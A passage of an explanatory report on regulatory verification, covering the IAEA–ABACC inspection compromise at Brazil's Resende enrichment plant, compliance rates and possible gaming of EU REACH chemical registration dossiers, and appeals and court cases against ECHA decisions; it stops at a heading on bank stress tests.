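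Inspectors returned on 16–18 November to check the plant's design. On 24 November Campos announced that Brazil had won approval, but the IAEA's spokeswoman said the agency was still completing its assessment. ElBaradei confirmed an agreement in principle a day later. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, published in January 2005, reported that the agency had accepted Brazil's proposal. INB began feeding in gas for tests that February, and Brazil formally opened the plant in May 2006.

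### How the compromise worked

The terms are confidential, but the published accounts agree on an outline. Brazil reportedly made the panels smaller. It could go on hiding the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades. For later modules it had to redesign the casings, presumably so that they would provide the concealment and the panels could be removed. If that is right, it partly answers Goldschmidt, because it implies that the first machines' casings left something sensitive exposed. In return, the IAEA got extra seals and surveillance at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

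The bargain was possible because the two sides cared about different parts of the machinery. Brazil could cover the bearings, because a rival could learn from them how to build a better centrifuge. Inspectors could still follow much of the piping, which, along with the valves, showed where the gas went.

Surprise visits did the rest. Castro, Peixoto and Vicens (2006), in *ABACC's Experience on Implementing Unannounced Inspection Regimens*, describe the routine at Brazil's enrichment plants:

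1. Inspectors from ABACC, the IAEA or both arrive at the gate without warning.
2. The operator must let them into the agreed points within two hours, and in some cases within one.
3. Where the agencies rely on a temporary perimeter around the machines, cameras record the interval, so that nobody can alter the cascade hall unobserved before the inspectors enter.
4. Inside, the inspectors check seals and camera records, compare the plant with its declared design, take measurements with instruments that they keep sealed on the site, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

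The two hours had been contentious. Brazil reportedly feared it could not cover its machines in that time, while an inspector would worry that a cheating operator could use the time to disconnect a pipe. The cameras address the inspector's worry without shortening the operator's time.

The inspectors did lose some certainty. Wiping surfaces for particles works best at detecting enrichment far above 5%, which would be hard to explain away. It works less well at detecting extra low-enriched uranium, because those particles resemble the declared product. Enriching uranium to 3.5% is already more than half the work needed for a bomb. To catch a hidden supply, the agencies depend on the cameras and on what they can see of the pipes, so they might miss a connection behind a remaining panel. Castro and colleagues concede that a broken camera can leave an inspection inconclusive.

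IAEA officials were still reportedly confident in the plan, although they had no general rule for determining in advance whether it would be adequate. *Safeguards Approaches for Black Box Processes or Facilities* (2013) examines plants where a state closes off part of a process, and concludes that the adequacy of safeguards depends on the plant's design and layout, the particular limits on access, and how much design information the state withholds.

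The Additional Protocol calls this kind of arrangement managed access. A state may request measures to protect proprietary information while inspectors get answers to their questions. Brazil negotiated for months to get something similar at Resende without the protocol, and has refused ever since to sign the protocol, which would give it the right to request such measures.

The dispute was over how much of a secret process inspectors could see, and it ended when both sides agreed on another way to check. It did not spread to the rest of Brazil's relationship with the IAEA. That November, a Brazilian official reminded American diplomats that the agency already had safeguards arrangements at 35 other Brazilian facilities and described the Resende talks as routine and technical, according to an embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. American confidence in Brazil surely helped, and it is hard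 to imagine the agency showing Iran the same patience that year. But the inspectors did not rely on trust, and held out for cameras and a look at the pipes.

### ABACC and the years since

ABACC had solved a similar problem in its early years, when it inspected Brazilian military sites that the IAEA could not yet enter and worked out a method that the navy would accept. Carlos Feu Alvim, a former secretary of ABACC, told Kassenova that this "was not an easy discussion". The IAEA later adopted the same method after its own long negotiation.

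At Resende, ABACC again accepted Brazil's terms months before the IAEA did. ABACC may have been more lenient because Brazil half-owns it. But Argentina owns the other half, and a Brazilian bomb would have threatened Argentina more than almost any other country. The IAEA did not have to decide whether ABACC was too lenient, because it kept its own inspectors and could make surprise visits independently.

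The joint system has lasted. By April 2025 ABACC had made more than 3,500 inspections in the two countries, most of them with the IAEA and over 350 unannounced, according to its secretary, Marzo (2025). ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025). In December 2025 six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors took a course on checking Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. Speakers came from INB and the navy's technology centre (ABACC, 2025), so the organisations that built and run the secret centrifuges now help train the people who inspect them.

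That cooperation has not led Brazil to accept broader inspections. In 2004 its ambassador in Washington said that it was studying the Additional Protocol, and the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, hinted that a settlement at Resende might allow Brazil to accept it. More than twenty years later Brazil still has no protocol. Kassenova found several reasons: resentment that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, fear of industrial espionage, worry about exposing a planned nuclear submarine, and the belief that ABACC is enough. Brazil has also faced few consequences for refusing. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but it accepted a regional system like ABACC's in the meantime. But ABACC can verify only what the two governments declare, so it cannot replace the protocol, which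 lets inspectors look for undeclared work.

At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) called Additional Protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" that nobody could make a condition of treaty rights. It also said it had been consulting both agencies since 2022 on special procedures for the submarine. The procedures are meant to keep the vessel's technology and operations secret while letting the IAEA confirm that Brazil has diverted no nuclear material.

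## REACH registration files and what checks of them found

REACH, the EU's chemicals law since 2007, requires companies to find out the hazards of their own products and report them. Companies have filed tens of thousands of registrations, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki mostly has to rely on the information they send. ECHA and two German agencies have tried to measure how many registrations meet the law. They found failure rates from 19% to 77%, but these rates don't all measure the same thing.

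### No data, no market

Under REACH's basic rule, known as "no data, no market", a firm that wants to make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year in the EU must first register it with ECHA. To register, the firm submits a dossier on what the substance is, how it affects people and wildlife, how customers use it and how to handle it safely.

REACH requires firms to know more about a substance the more of it they sell. The requirements rise in four bands, starting at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and the long animal studies that cost the most are required mainly in the upper two. Firms had to register existing substances above 1,000 tonnes, along with the most hazardous ones, by the end of November 2010. The deadline was in 2013 for those above 100 tonnes and in May 2018 for the rest.

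Companies that sell the same substance file together. A lead registrant submits the shared hazard data and the others join its submission, so nobody repeats an animal test. A firm can also opt out and file its own data.

When a dossier arrives, ECHA checks that every required element is there, but not whether it is any good. Until 2016 a computer did this alone. Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing REACH*, a study for the German Environment Agency, found that dossiers without meaningful information had entered the system this way, and wrote that ECHA had "put the entire REACH registration regime at risk". After a ruling by ECHA's Board of Appeal, staff began reading some submissions. They read 31% in 2025, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That year ECHA sent back 639 dossiers for more information, refused 151 registrations for missing data or unpaid fees, and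 granted 13,600.

The makers of the chemicals that Europe uses most had registered by 2013, before the stricter check began. ECHA can refuse a registration number to a new registrant, but Führ and colleagues point out that an old dossier keeps its number even if a later update shows that it was never complete.

In a compliance check, ECHA's scientists compare a dossier with the legal requirements. According to ECHA's *Dossier Evaluation* (2023), if they find a gap, ECHA sends a draft decision to all the registrants in the joint submission who would have to fill it. The firms and the member states can comment before the final decision sets a deadline for the missing data. By the estimates Führ and colleagues collected, one check takes 461 days on average, and one staff member can do about five a year. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each band.

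ECHA publishes much of each dossier online, including study summaries. It normally keeps exact tonnages secret, and firms can ask it to withhold other details. Since 2012 the website has also named the registrants of each substance, except those who persuaded ECHA that their name was confidential. Since 2018 it has shown the progress of each compliance check and, at the end, the text of the decision, but ECHA blacks out the recipients' names.

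### How many dossiers fail

In *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, ECHA announced that by the end of 2013 it had concluded 1,130 checks, covering 5.7% of the dossiers above 100 tonnes from the first deadline. It found 69% of the checked dossiers non-compliant. It had chosen some dossiers at random and others because they raised concerns. About 30% of the checks covered the whole dossier, and the rest covered only particular parts.

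Geert Dancet, then ECHA's executive director, said a high failure rate was to be expected because the agency had aimed most checks at dossiers "with most apparent shortcomings". The 69% failure rate therefore reflects both the quality of the dossiers and ECHA's skill at spotting bad ones.

By the end of 2017 ECHA had checked 1,350 dossiers in the top band, of which 69% failed, and 430 in the band below, of which 77% failed. Here too, ECHA had chosen dossiers it suspected of having gaps, and its *Evaluation under REACH* (2018) attributes both failure rates to that. ECHA had checked a smaller share of the lower band (3.8% against 7.3%) and may have started with the most suspicious dossiers, so the higher failure rate there doesn't necessarily mean that its dossiers were worse.

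For Germany's environment agency (UBA), the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) screened nearly all the dossiers that lead and individual registrants had filed in 2010 for substances above 1,000 tonnes. Three staff went through the 1,932 dossiers in five months, according to Eisenträger's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015). They looked at seven requirements, called endpoints, such as harm to reproduction and whether the substance breaks down in the environment.

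To judge consistently at that speed, the screeners used decision trees. For bioaccumulation, for example, which is the tendency of a substance to build up in living things, a fish study on the registered substance passed if it followed the current international guideline and failed if it followed certain outdated ones. If the firm argued that the molecule was too big to get into cells, the screeners marked the endpoint "complex", because scientists disagree about that argument.

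Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, were able to assess 1,814 dossiers fully. At least one endpoint failed in 58% of them. Another 42% had no failures but had at least one endpoint that the screeners could not settle. Only one dossier complied on every point. The German Environment Agency's *Chemicals Regulation REACH* adds that 27% failed two or more requirements.

The finding that only one dossier in 1,814 was compliant is less alarming than it looks, because a single unsettled argument was enough to keep a dossier out of the compliant group. The screeners also judged dossiers from 2010 against the newest science. They were more lenient on other points. If a firm skipped the fish study because its substance dissolved poorly in fat, they accepted the firm's solubility figure without checking it.

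By the time BfR held a workshop in August 2018, the project covered more than 3,800 dossiers, including those in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. BfR (2018) reported that, averaged over the endpoints, 32% of results for the largest-volume substances were non-compliant and 31% were compliant. In the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, 19% were non-compliant and 44% were compliant. About 37% remained undecided in both bands, and the work was not quite finished.

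| Who checked | Which dossiers | What the percentage counts | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA, to 2013 | 1,130 above 100 tonnes, mostly suspect ones | dossiers with a fault in the parts checked | 69% | none |
| ECHA, to 2017 | 1,350 above 1,000 tonnes, mostly suspect ones | dossiers with a fault in the parts checked | 69% | none |
| ECHA, to 2017 | 430 of 100–1,000 tonnes, mostly suspect ones | dossiers with a fault in the parts checked | 77% | none |
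| Springer and colleagues | 1,814 above 1,000 tonnes, nearly all | dossiers that failed at least one endpoint | 58% | 42% |
| BfR | above 1,000 tonnes | average failure rate per endpoint | 32% | 37% |
| BfR | 100–1,000 tonnes | average failure rate per endpoint | 19% | 37% |

It is tempting to read the drop from 58% to 32% as progress. But a dossier has several chances to fail, so the share of dossiers with a fault is always at least as high as the average failure rate per endpoint, and usually much higher. Suppose each of seven endpoints fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The share of dossiers with at least one failure is then

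1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

For the same reason, it is less surprising that only one dossier complied on all seven endpoints. If each endpoint is compliant 31% of the time, and we again assume independence, the probability that a dossier passes all seven is 0.31⁷, or about 0.03%. The expected number of fully compliant dossiers among 1,814 is then about 0.5.

Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, nevertheless reported the 32% as the share of large-volume chemicals that broke the rules. That probably made the industry look more compliant than it was, since the earlier screening had already found a fault in 58% of those dossiers.

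ECHA and BfR chose and judged dossiers in quite different ways, but both found serious gaps in a large share of those for high-volume substances. None of these numbers gives the failure rate for all REACH dossiers.

### Error or gaming?

Firms save money by submitting incomplete dossiers, so some may have left gaps deliberately to game the rules. Others may have misunderstood what the law required. Some typical faults are better evidence than others of whether a gap was deliberate.

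A frequent fault in the German screening was that a firm registered one substance but cited a study of another. This is probably error more often than gaming, because the dossier lists the material the laboratory tested, so anyone who reads it can see the mismatch. The mistake is also easy to make, since many industrial chemicals are mixtures that vary in composition and firms had a stock of studies from before REACH. Up to 2017, 16% of the information requests in ECHA's compliance decisions were about the identity of the substance.

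Waivers leave more room for gaming. REACH lets a firm skip a test if it can justify doing so, for instance because nobody is exposed to the substance. BfR found that registrants departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the endpoints it assessed, and that their reasons were often insufficient. Some of the law's annexes require further study only if the chemical safety assessment, which the firm writes, indicates a need for it. A firm that does a cursory assessment may therefore honestly report that it found no need. Führ and colleagues think the annexes' vague wording hinders both the firms that want to comply and the authorities that have to request the data.

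Data borrowed from a similar substance, which regulators call read-across, are hardest to classify. Read-across avoids animal testing, which REACH treats as a last resort, and saves the firm the cost of a test. It is sound only if the two substances behave alike in the body, and a reviewer cannot judge this if the firm asserts it without evidence. According to EEB's *Debunking CEFIC's simplification agenda* (2026), ECHA has found that many such departures from standard testing lacked adequate scientific justification. But firms received mixed signals, since in 2015 the European Ombudsman criticised ECHA for neglecting the aim of avoiding animal tests when it examined firms' testing proposals.

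A pattern of missing tests is weak evidence that firms are gaming the rules, because they have a duty to avoid animal tests and skipping them also saves money. Normally, mistakes that consistently favor a firm would suggest gaming, since honest mistakes should sometimes cost it money.

Firms' behaviour after a check is somewhat more informative. Führ and colleagues report that about three-quarters of registrants supplied what ECHA demanded by the deadline, and another 13% did so after national authorities stepped in. In ECHA's 2017 follow-up, 85% of the endpoints it reviewed had become compliant, though these included tests that firms had proposed themselves. Most firms evidently do not defy the agency, and they appeal only about 3% of its decisions.

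But a firm that wanted to save money would also comply when asked. Suppose a study costs €1 million. A firm that leaves it out and then receives a decision pays only what it would have had to pay anyway, and it has gone on selling in the meantime. If the chance of a check is 20%, leaving the study out costs €200,000 on average. In the simple model of when firms report, honest reporting is cheaper if C < p × F, where C is the cost of doing the study now, p is the chance of a check, and F is the cost of being caught without the study. Unless a national authority adds a fine, F is about the same as C, so the condition fails even if ECHA checks every dossier. More checks would shrink the saving, but removing it would take a penalty or the loss of the right to sell. Führ and colleagues also complain that a firm that skipped the test has saved money that its law-abiding competitor spent.

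Some firms' neglect of their REACH dossiers does not look deliberate. REACH requires firms to update their dossiers when they learn something new, and ECHA reported in 2018 that many had never updated theirs. Citeline's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* reports that a study commissioned by ECHA found that firms did not know about the duty, could not tell which of them was responsible, or lacked the staff. Food Packaging Forum reported that ECHA's 2021 review cited a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updates and 18% were in breach of the duty.

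### The industry's defence

Industry has not disputed that many dossiers need work, but it does dispute the motive attributed to firms. After the 2018 results, Cefic (2018), the European chemical industry's trade association, agreed that both companies and authorities had to do more. Cefic's slides from the BfR workshop, *Compliance with REACH requirements*, describe companies that rushed to meet the deadlines and believed, based on their experience of earlier legislation, that their dossiers were good. CHEManager's *CEFIC Working to Improve REACh Compliance* reports that Utz Tillmann, then head of the German industry association VCI, argued that the dossier rules changed during the registration period and that firms could not revise so much data quickly.

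This argument has considerable merit. Führ and colleagues opposed lax dossiers but also wanted clearer annexes. The German screeners failed some studies for following guidelines that had since become outdated. BfR also found a lower failure rate in the 100–1,000 tonne band, where most firms filed three years later. That is consistent with firms learning, though the band also requires fewer studies.

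Changing guidance cannot explain why a firm submitted a toxicity study of the wrong substance. It also excuses a deficient dossier only for a while, because firms have a duty to update their dossiers. Some firms probably were honestly confused at first and later found that staying confused had few consequences.

### More checks, and a voluntary clean-up

After pressure from the European Parliament, ECHA and the European Commission published a joint action plan of 15 measures in June 2019. The most concrete was to raise the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%, which the Commission wrote into law in April 2020. Other measures aimed to clarify the annexes.

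ECHA met the new target by the end of 2023, having checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of the total, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Checks More than 20 Percent of REACH Registration Dossiers for Compliance* (2024). The work grew less than these figures suggest, because one check of a joint submission counts for every firm in it. In 2023, 301 checks covered more than 1,750 registrations. This is a fair way to count, since those firms share the same gaps, but checking 20% of registrations means checking well under 20% of the underlying data sets.

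In 2019 industry launched its own plan, under which Cefic members who sign up re-examine their old dossiers and report their progress every year (Cefic, 2025). By the end of 2024, lead registrants and firms that file alone had re-examined 5,833 dossiers (Warmington, 2025). About 73% of those re-examined in 2024 needed new information, such as hazard data or a better description of the substance. The firms compiled these figures themselves, and nobody knows how thorough their reviews were. Still, an industry trying only to look good would be unlikely to report that it had to amend nearly three-quarters of the files it reopened that year.

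### Naming firms and cancelling registrations

In October 2018 the EEB called for harsher measures. It wanted ECHA to stop registering non-compliant dossiers, withdraw the registrations of those already in the system, and publish which dossiers complied and which did not, "naming, shaming or praising" them.

Führ and colleagues supported a milder version. They thought ECHA could already withdraw a registration number under general principles of EU administrative law, although they would have preferred an explicit power. They argued that naming firms would make all firms more careful, including those ECHA had not checked, because they would fear for their reputations. They also thought the present secrecy was unfair. Anyone can look up who registered a substance and read that ECHA found gaps in its data, so a company that did everything right may come under suspicion along with the one that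 did not. They proposed naming firms only in serious cases, such as deliberate deception, and not for mere carelessness.

That limit is sensible but hard to apply, because ECHA would have to decide which firms meant to deceive, and the typical faults rarely show intent. Joint submissions add another difficulty, because a small importer that relied on the lead registrant's data could be listed as an offender for a study it never saw.

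On the other hand, publication would not discourage honesty here as it can with accident reports. Naming a firm after a failed check punishes it for what it left out, which gives firms more reason not to conceal information. If ECHA also named firms that corrected their own dossiers, it would discourage honesty, and Cefic's voluntary programme might not survive.

ECHA issued 206 decisions invalidating or revoking registrations in 2025, more than the 150 it had expected. The reasons it mentions are mostly administrative: companies that no longer exist, EU sanctions, and an article that covers firms which stop making a substance after they receive a draft decision. The total is therefore not clear evidence of the purge the EEB asked for.

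### The latest figures and the abandoned revision

ECHA completed 214 checks in 2025, 190 of them full ones, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). That was down from the 313 that Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* gives for 2024. ECHA fell 10 short of its target of 200 full checks and completed 180 of 200 planned follow-up reviews. It blamed staffing changes and computer problems. This brought the total number of registrations checked to 16,100, or 23.5% of all those submitted.

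ECHA published its five-year review of REACH in June 2026. From 2021 to 2025 it issued 1,198 compliance decisions that demanded 6,693 pieces of information, between five and six per decision, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026). By then it had checked 34.5% of the high-tonnage substances, but it still found substantial non-compliance in many dossiers and had a backlog of follow-up work. Firms were also still slow to update their registrations, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). ECHA was still choosing dossiers that it suspected of having gaps, so the average dossier may have improved even though checks kept finding failures. Repeating the German screening on the current files would be the best way to find out, but nobody has done so.

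A general revision of REACH might have given ECHA stronger tools. The Commission announced one in 2020, and the changes under discussion included stronger compliance checks, according to European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*. The Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not go ahead with the revision. She thought it would be wrong to reopen the law when companies need legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reported that Cefic and VCI welcomed the decision and environmental groups opposed it.

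The Commission can still make smaller changes without a new law from the Parliament and the member states' council, as it did when it raised the checking target in 2020. Cefic wants such changes to give firms more freedom to use read-across and other alternatives to standard tests. The EEB objects that ECHA has repeatedly named these alternatives as a main reason why dossiers fail.

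## Appeals, court cases and information requests under REACH

Firms and ECHA also argue, dossier by dossier, about alternatives to testing. When ECHA rejects a firm's borrowed data and orders a study, the firm can challenge the order, first within the agency and then in the EU courts. Few firms do, and those that do usually object to the cost of producing data, seldom to having to disclose it.

### From a draft decision to the courts

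A firm that disagrees with a compliance check can go through four stages:

1. It comments on ECHA's draft decision. It normally gets one chance, though ECHA must hear it again if the final decision would rest on new facts or legal points.
2. Within three months of the final decision, it appeals to ECHA's Board of Appeal.
3. If it loses there, it asks the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision.
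4. It appeals to the Court of Justice, which since May 2019 has accepted such cases only if they raise a significant question of EU law.

The Board belongs to ECHA but decides independently. Three members hear each case, including at least one lawyer and one technical expert. They can annul ECHA's decision, send it back or replace it with their own. In a 2021 report on the Board, Führ and colleagues point out that an appeal automatically suspends the decision, so the firm need not start the study until the Board has ruled. A lawsuit in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the decision. ECHA has 30 days after an appeal arrives to correct its own decision.

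The Board examines the science more closely than judges do. The General Court explained in a 2019 case about the rubber additive BENPAT that EU judges look only for manifest errors in complex scientific assessments, while the Board has the expertise to look for any error. The firm must still show where the error is, because the Board does not have to assess the substance from scratch.

Some disputes do not go through the Board. If the member states cannot agree unanimously on a draft, the Commission decides, and a firm that wants to challenge the decision must go straight to the General Court. Firms must also go straight to the Court to challenge ECHA's listing of a substance as especially hazardous.

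### How many decisions firms appeal

The Commission, ECHA and the Board of Appeal all expected more appeals than they got, according to CHEManager's *European Chemicals Agency and The Appeals Process*. ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2018) reported that the Board had received 120 appeals from 221 appellants by June 2018. Führ and colleagues put the total at 170 by June 2020, including 15 under a separate law on biocides. In 2025 ECHA received only nine REACH appeals.

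We also need the number of decisions to calculate an appeal rate. The decision counts in the table come from ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021) and, for 2025, from ChemRadar. "Dossier decisions" are compliance checks and rulings on tests that firms propose.

| Type of decision | Decisions | Appeals | Appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier decisions, early 2021 | 114 in four months | 4 in five months | about 3.5% |
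| Dossier decisions, 2025 | 323 | at most 9 | at most 2.8% |
| Substance evaluation decisions, about 2021 | not given | not given | almost 25% |

The dossier rates are approximate. Firms have three months to appeal, so some of the 2021 appeals concerned earlier decisions, and the 2025 total of nine appeals covers every kind of REACH decision. But both rates are consistent with the roughly 3% that Führ and colleagues gave for compliance decisions.

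Substance evaluation is much more contentious. A national authority investigates whether a chemical poses a risk, and ECHA can then demand information beyond the standard list. ECHA must first show a potential risk that needs clarifying, which gives the firm more to dispute. ECHA makes few of these decisions (12 in 2025).

The number of appeals is also a poor guide to the number of disputes. At least 14 of the 50 appeals filed between June 2018 and June 2020 concerned a single group of related substances. But firms often appeal together. 80 appellants brought 16 appeals in 2015.

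### Who wins

By June 2018, appellants had withdrawn 51% of the closed cases, and the Board had upheld half of the rest and dismissed the other half. Two years later, 35% of all 170 cases had been withdrawn, 22% upheld and 20% dismissed, while 22% were still pending. Of the closed cases, 45% had been withdrawn, 29% upheld and 26% dismissed.

In most of the appeals that firms withdrew before June 2018, ECHA had corrected its decision or settled. If we add the appeals that the Board upheld, more than half of the firms that appealed got at least part of what they wanted. We can infer little from this about the 97% of decisions that firms did not appeal, since firms tend to appeal when they expect to win.

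An upheld appeal does not always mean that ECHA got the science wrong either. In the dispute over the group of related substances, the firms wanted to test four of them and apply the results to the rest. The Board accepted ECHA's rejection of this plan but annulled 14 decisions because ECHA had addressed them only to the lead registrants, not to the other firms that would share the duty.

### Tests: Esso Raffinage

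In 2012 ECHA told the oil refiner Esso Raffinage to supply a study, in a second animal species, of harm to unborn young. Esso instead sent other evidence that it argued made the study unnecessary. ECHA found this evidence inadequate, and in 2015 it sent the French authorities a letter called a statement of non-compliance so that they could enforce the original decision. ECHA maintained that the letter was not legally binding, in which case Esso could not have challenged it.

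Esso sued anyway. According to Krogerus' *ECHA Board of Appeal decisions in the Symrise and SI Group cases*, the General Court held in May 2018 that the letter amounted to a decision and annulled it, rejecting ECHA's arguments, which France and Germany had supported. Germany appealed, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in January 2021 (case C-471/18 P). It held that ECHA itself must judge whether substitute evidence complies with the law, using the same procedure as for the original decision, in which the firm can comment on a draft.

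ECHA now issues a follow-up decision when it rejects such evidence, and the firm can appeal that decision to the Board. If a firm fails to respond, ECHA notifies national enforcement authorities directly.

The extra protection can prolong a case for years. Führ and colleagues describe one in which ECHA sent the firm a draft decision in November 2013, but the Board did not confirm until October 2020 that the firm still owed the study. The Board limited the benefit of delay, though, by ruling that ECHA did not have to set a new deadline.

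A firm can also avoid a study by moving to a lower tonnage band. In case A-001-2023 a firm did this after receiving a draft decision. ECHA recorded the firm's argument that the agency could not presume the firm was trying to escape its responsibilities. The Board annulled the part of the decision that still held the firm to the higher band's requirements. The firm may have changed bands to avoid the study or because it was selling less, and the change alone does not show which.

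### Hazard listing: bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is used in hard plastics and the linings of some food cans. ECHA had already listed it as a "substance of very high concern" because of its effects on people, and in January 2018 it added hormone disruption in wildlife as a further reason. Suppliers of products that contain more than 0.1% of a listed substance must tell their business customers, and the Commission may later ban uses that it has not authorised.

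PlasticsEurope, the plastics makers' trade association, asked the General Court to annul the new entry. It argued that ECHA had relied on exploratory studies that did not follow standard test methods and had given other studies too little weight. The General Court rejected the case in December 2020, and the Court of Justice dismissed the association's appeal in March 2023 (C-119/21 P). The courts held that ECHA could consider non-standard studies along with the rest of the evidence, and they would not substitute their own view of complex science for ECHA's.

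The entry stayed on the list. The rulings also made it harder for an industry to overturn a listing by attacking the design of individual studies. ECHA often rejects firms' own departures from standard tests, but those cases raise a different legal question. A firm that wants to skip a test must show that it can do without the result, while for this kind of listing ECHA needs evidence only of "probable" serious effects.

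### Public access: ClientEarth and ChemSec

In December 2010 the environmental law group ClientEarth and the Swedish campaign group ChemSec asked ECHA who made or imported several hundred hazardous chemicals, and in exactly what quantities. ECHA refused, and the two groups sued in 2011.

ECHA began publishing registrants' names in 2012, while the case was pending, so the General Court had little left to decide about names when it ruled in September 2015 (case T-245/11). ECHA won on exact tonnages because REACH presumes that disclosing them would harm a firm's commercial interests. The groups argued that tonnages were information about emissions into the environment, which the public has a stronger right to see, but the court held that putting a chemical on the market is not the same as releasing it.

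The lawsuit may have led ECHA to publish names sooner, but ECHA did so before any ruling required it. People still ask ECHA for more information. It expected 100 requests for documents in 2024 and handled 145, many of them larger than in earlier years. It handled another 140 in 2025.

### Data-sharing: the dye makers

Latecomers to a joint submission must pay a share of the cost of its animal studies. If the firms cannot agree on terms, a latecomer can ask ECHA for permission to refer to the studies. ECHA grants permission only if the latecomer has made "every effort" to reach an agreement.

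Several firms that wanted to register dyes asked for this permission, but ECHA refused because it found that they had not tried hard enough. They had not said clearly which of them meant to register which dye. On appeal, the Board held that ECHA had overlooked the earlier registrant's conduct. That registrant had never provided an itemised list of its data and costs, which breached its duty to be transparent. The Board annulled the refusal and ordered ECHA to grant permission.

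Along with related rulings from July 2020, this changed how ECHA settles such disputes. ECHA used to weigh how sincerely each side had negotiated, but it must now largely assess whether the terms on offer are transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. This helps latecomers, who have the weaker bargaining position. In another case, the Board found that a registrant had abused its position by asking a latecomer to pay a fee merely to continue negotiating.

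Disputes between competing firms have also exposed bad dossiers. REACheck Solutions, the lead registrant for charcoal, objected when ECHA accepted another firm's entirely separate registration. The Board ruled in 2016 that a firm cannot opt out of the joint submission completely. That ruling led ECHA's staff to start reading some new submissions. REACheck was defending its own interests, but it had more reason than ECHA to look closely at a competitor's file.

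### What the disputes were about

Only the ClientEarth case was about disclosure itself, and campaigners brought it because they wanted more disclosure. The bisphenol A case was about how a regulator used hazard data. Much of that data came from university laboratories, so the dispute might have arisen even if firms had never filed a dossier.

Esso and the dye makers disputed who must produce data and who must pay for them. Most appeals are of this kind because they concern compliance checks and other registration matters. Lexgo's *ECHA Board of Appeal annuls ECHA's decision on substance evaluation* describes a case in which the Board annulled a demand for a test because ECHA had not worked out which registrants should share the cost.

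Objections to the cost of information and objections to its use are harder to separate than this suggests. A firm may object to the price of a study when its main fear is that the result could lead to a hazard listing and lost sales. The appeals do not show which worry came first. Still, REACH is unusual among disclosure laws because it requires firms to produce expensive information as well as hand it over. Its lawsuits are therefore weak evidence that firms would resist as much if they only had to report what they already knew.

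### Does an appeal body feed conflict or contain it?

Mercedes Ortuño, the Board's chairman in 2018, called the appeals process a "powerful filter" that keeps disputes out of the EU courts. Ortuño had an interest in saying so, but the figures support the claim. Only three of more than 100 Board decisions had reached the General Court by then. Only one of those three challenges came from the firm that had appealed to the Board. The others came from Germany and an animal welfare group.

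The Board also narrows what the parties argue about. In two cases, the dispute was over particular tests rather than whether ECHA may demand data at all. Four makers of industrial chemicals, including Nouryon and Arkema, objected to part of a large reproductive toxicity study, and the Board struck out only the tests of learning and memory, Chemycal reported. In May 2026 it ruled for the German company LANXESS on similarly limited grounds. ECHA could ask for additional information, but the provision it had cited did not allow it to demand a developmental neurotoxicity study, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal* (2026).

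Critics can argue that an appeal is an easy way to delay a decision. The average case took about 15 months up to 2018 and 19 months in the year to May 2021, when the Board was one permanent member short. Führ and colleagues want the Board to decide case by case whether to suspend a decision, which would reduce the incentive to drag out proceedings.

How strong is that incentive? Suppose a study costs €1 million and the firm can earn 5% a year on the money. A delay of 15 months is then worth

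€1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1.25 = €62,500

A notice of appeal averages more than 500 pages with its annexes, so legal fees could easily use up that sum. Delay alone seldom justifies the cost of an appeal. An appeal pays much better when the study might end profitable sales, and the public also has the most to lose from delay in those cases.

Other signs also point to friction. The Board's rules allow a firm and ECHA to reach an "amicable agreement", but by June 2018 only one appellant had asked for one, and ECHA declined. In its *Annual Report 2023*, ECHA counted more than 50 pending legal cases and expected litigation to continue at the same level or rise. That total includes cases in which ECHA only supported the Commission, and most of the judgments it received were in its favor. In 2025 no court ruled against ECHA, and the Board fully annulled only one of its decisions, on procedural grounds.

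For dossier decisions, the evidence favours the view that the Board of Appeal limits conflict, since firms seldom appeal, often settle and rarely go on to court. Some firms do appeal repeatedly. Companies in the BASF group filed at least five appeals between 2014 and 2018, which fits Coglianese's finding that organisations with the closest ties to a regulator sue it most. Substance evaluation seems less cooperative, because firms contest almost a quarter of decisions, though even there they appeal to the agency's own Board before going to court.

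They may be less willing to do so if they come to doubt the Board's independence. ECHA's management board has decided that the Board's members will no longer be permanent staff, which could make them more independent of the agency. But a draft EU regulation, published in May 2026 and summarised in Europalov's *Det europeiske kjemikaliebyrås klageinstans* (2026), could make the Board less independent. It would have ECHA's executive director, who heads the agency whose decisions firms are appealing, appoint the Registrar, who manages the appeals. The Board's chairman currently makes that appointment, and the Registrar would still report to the chairman on the handling of cases.

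## Publishing the results of bank stress tests

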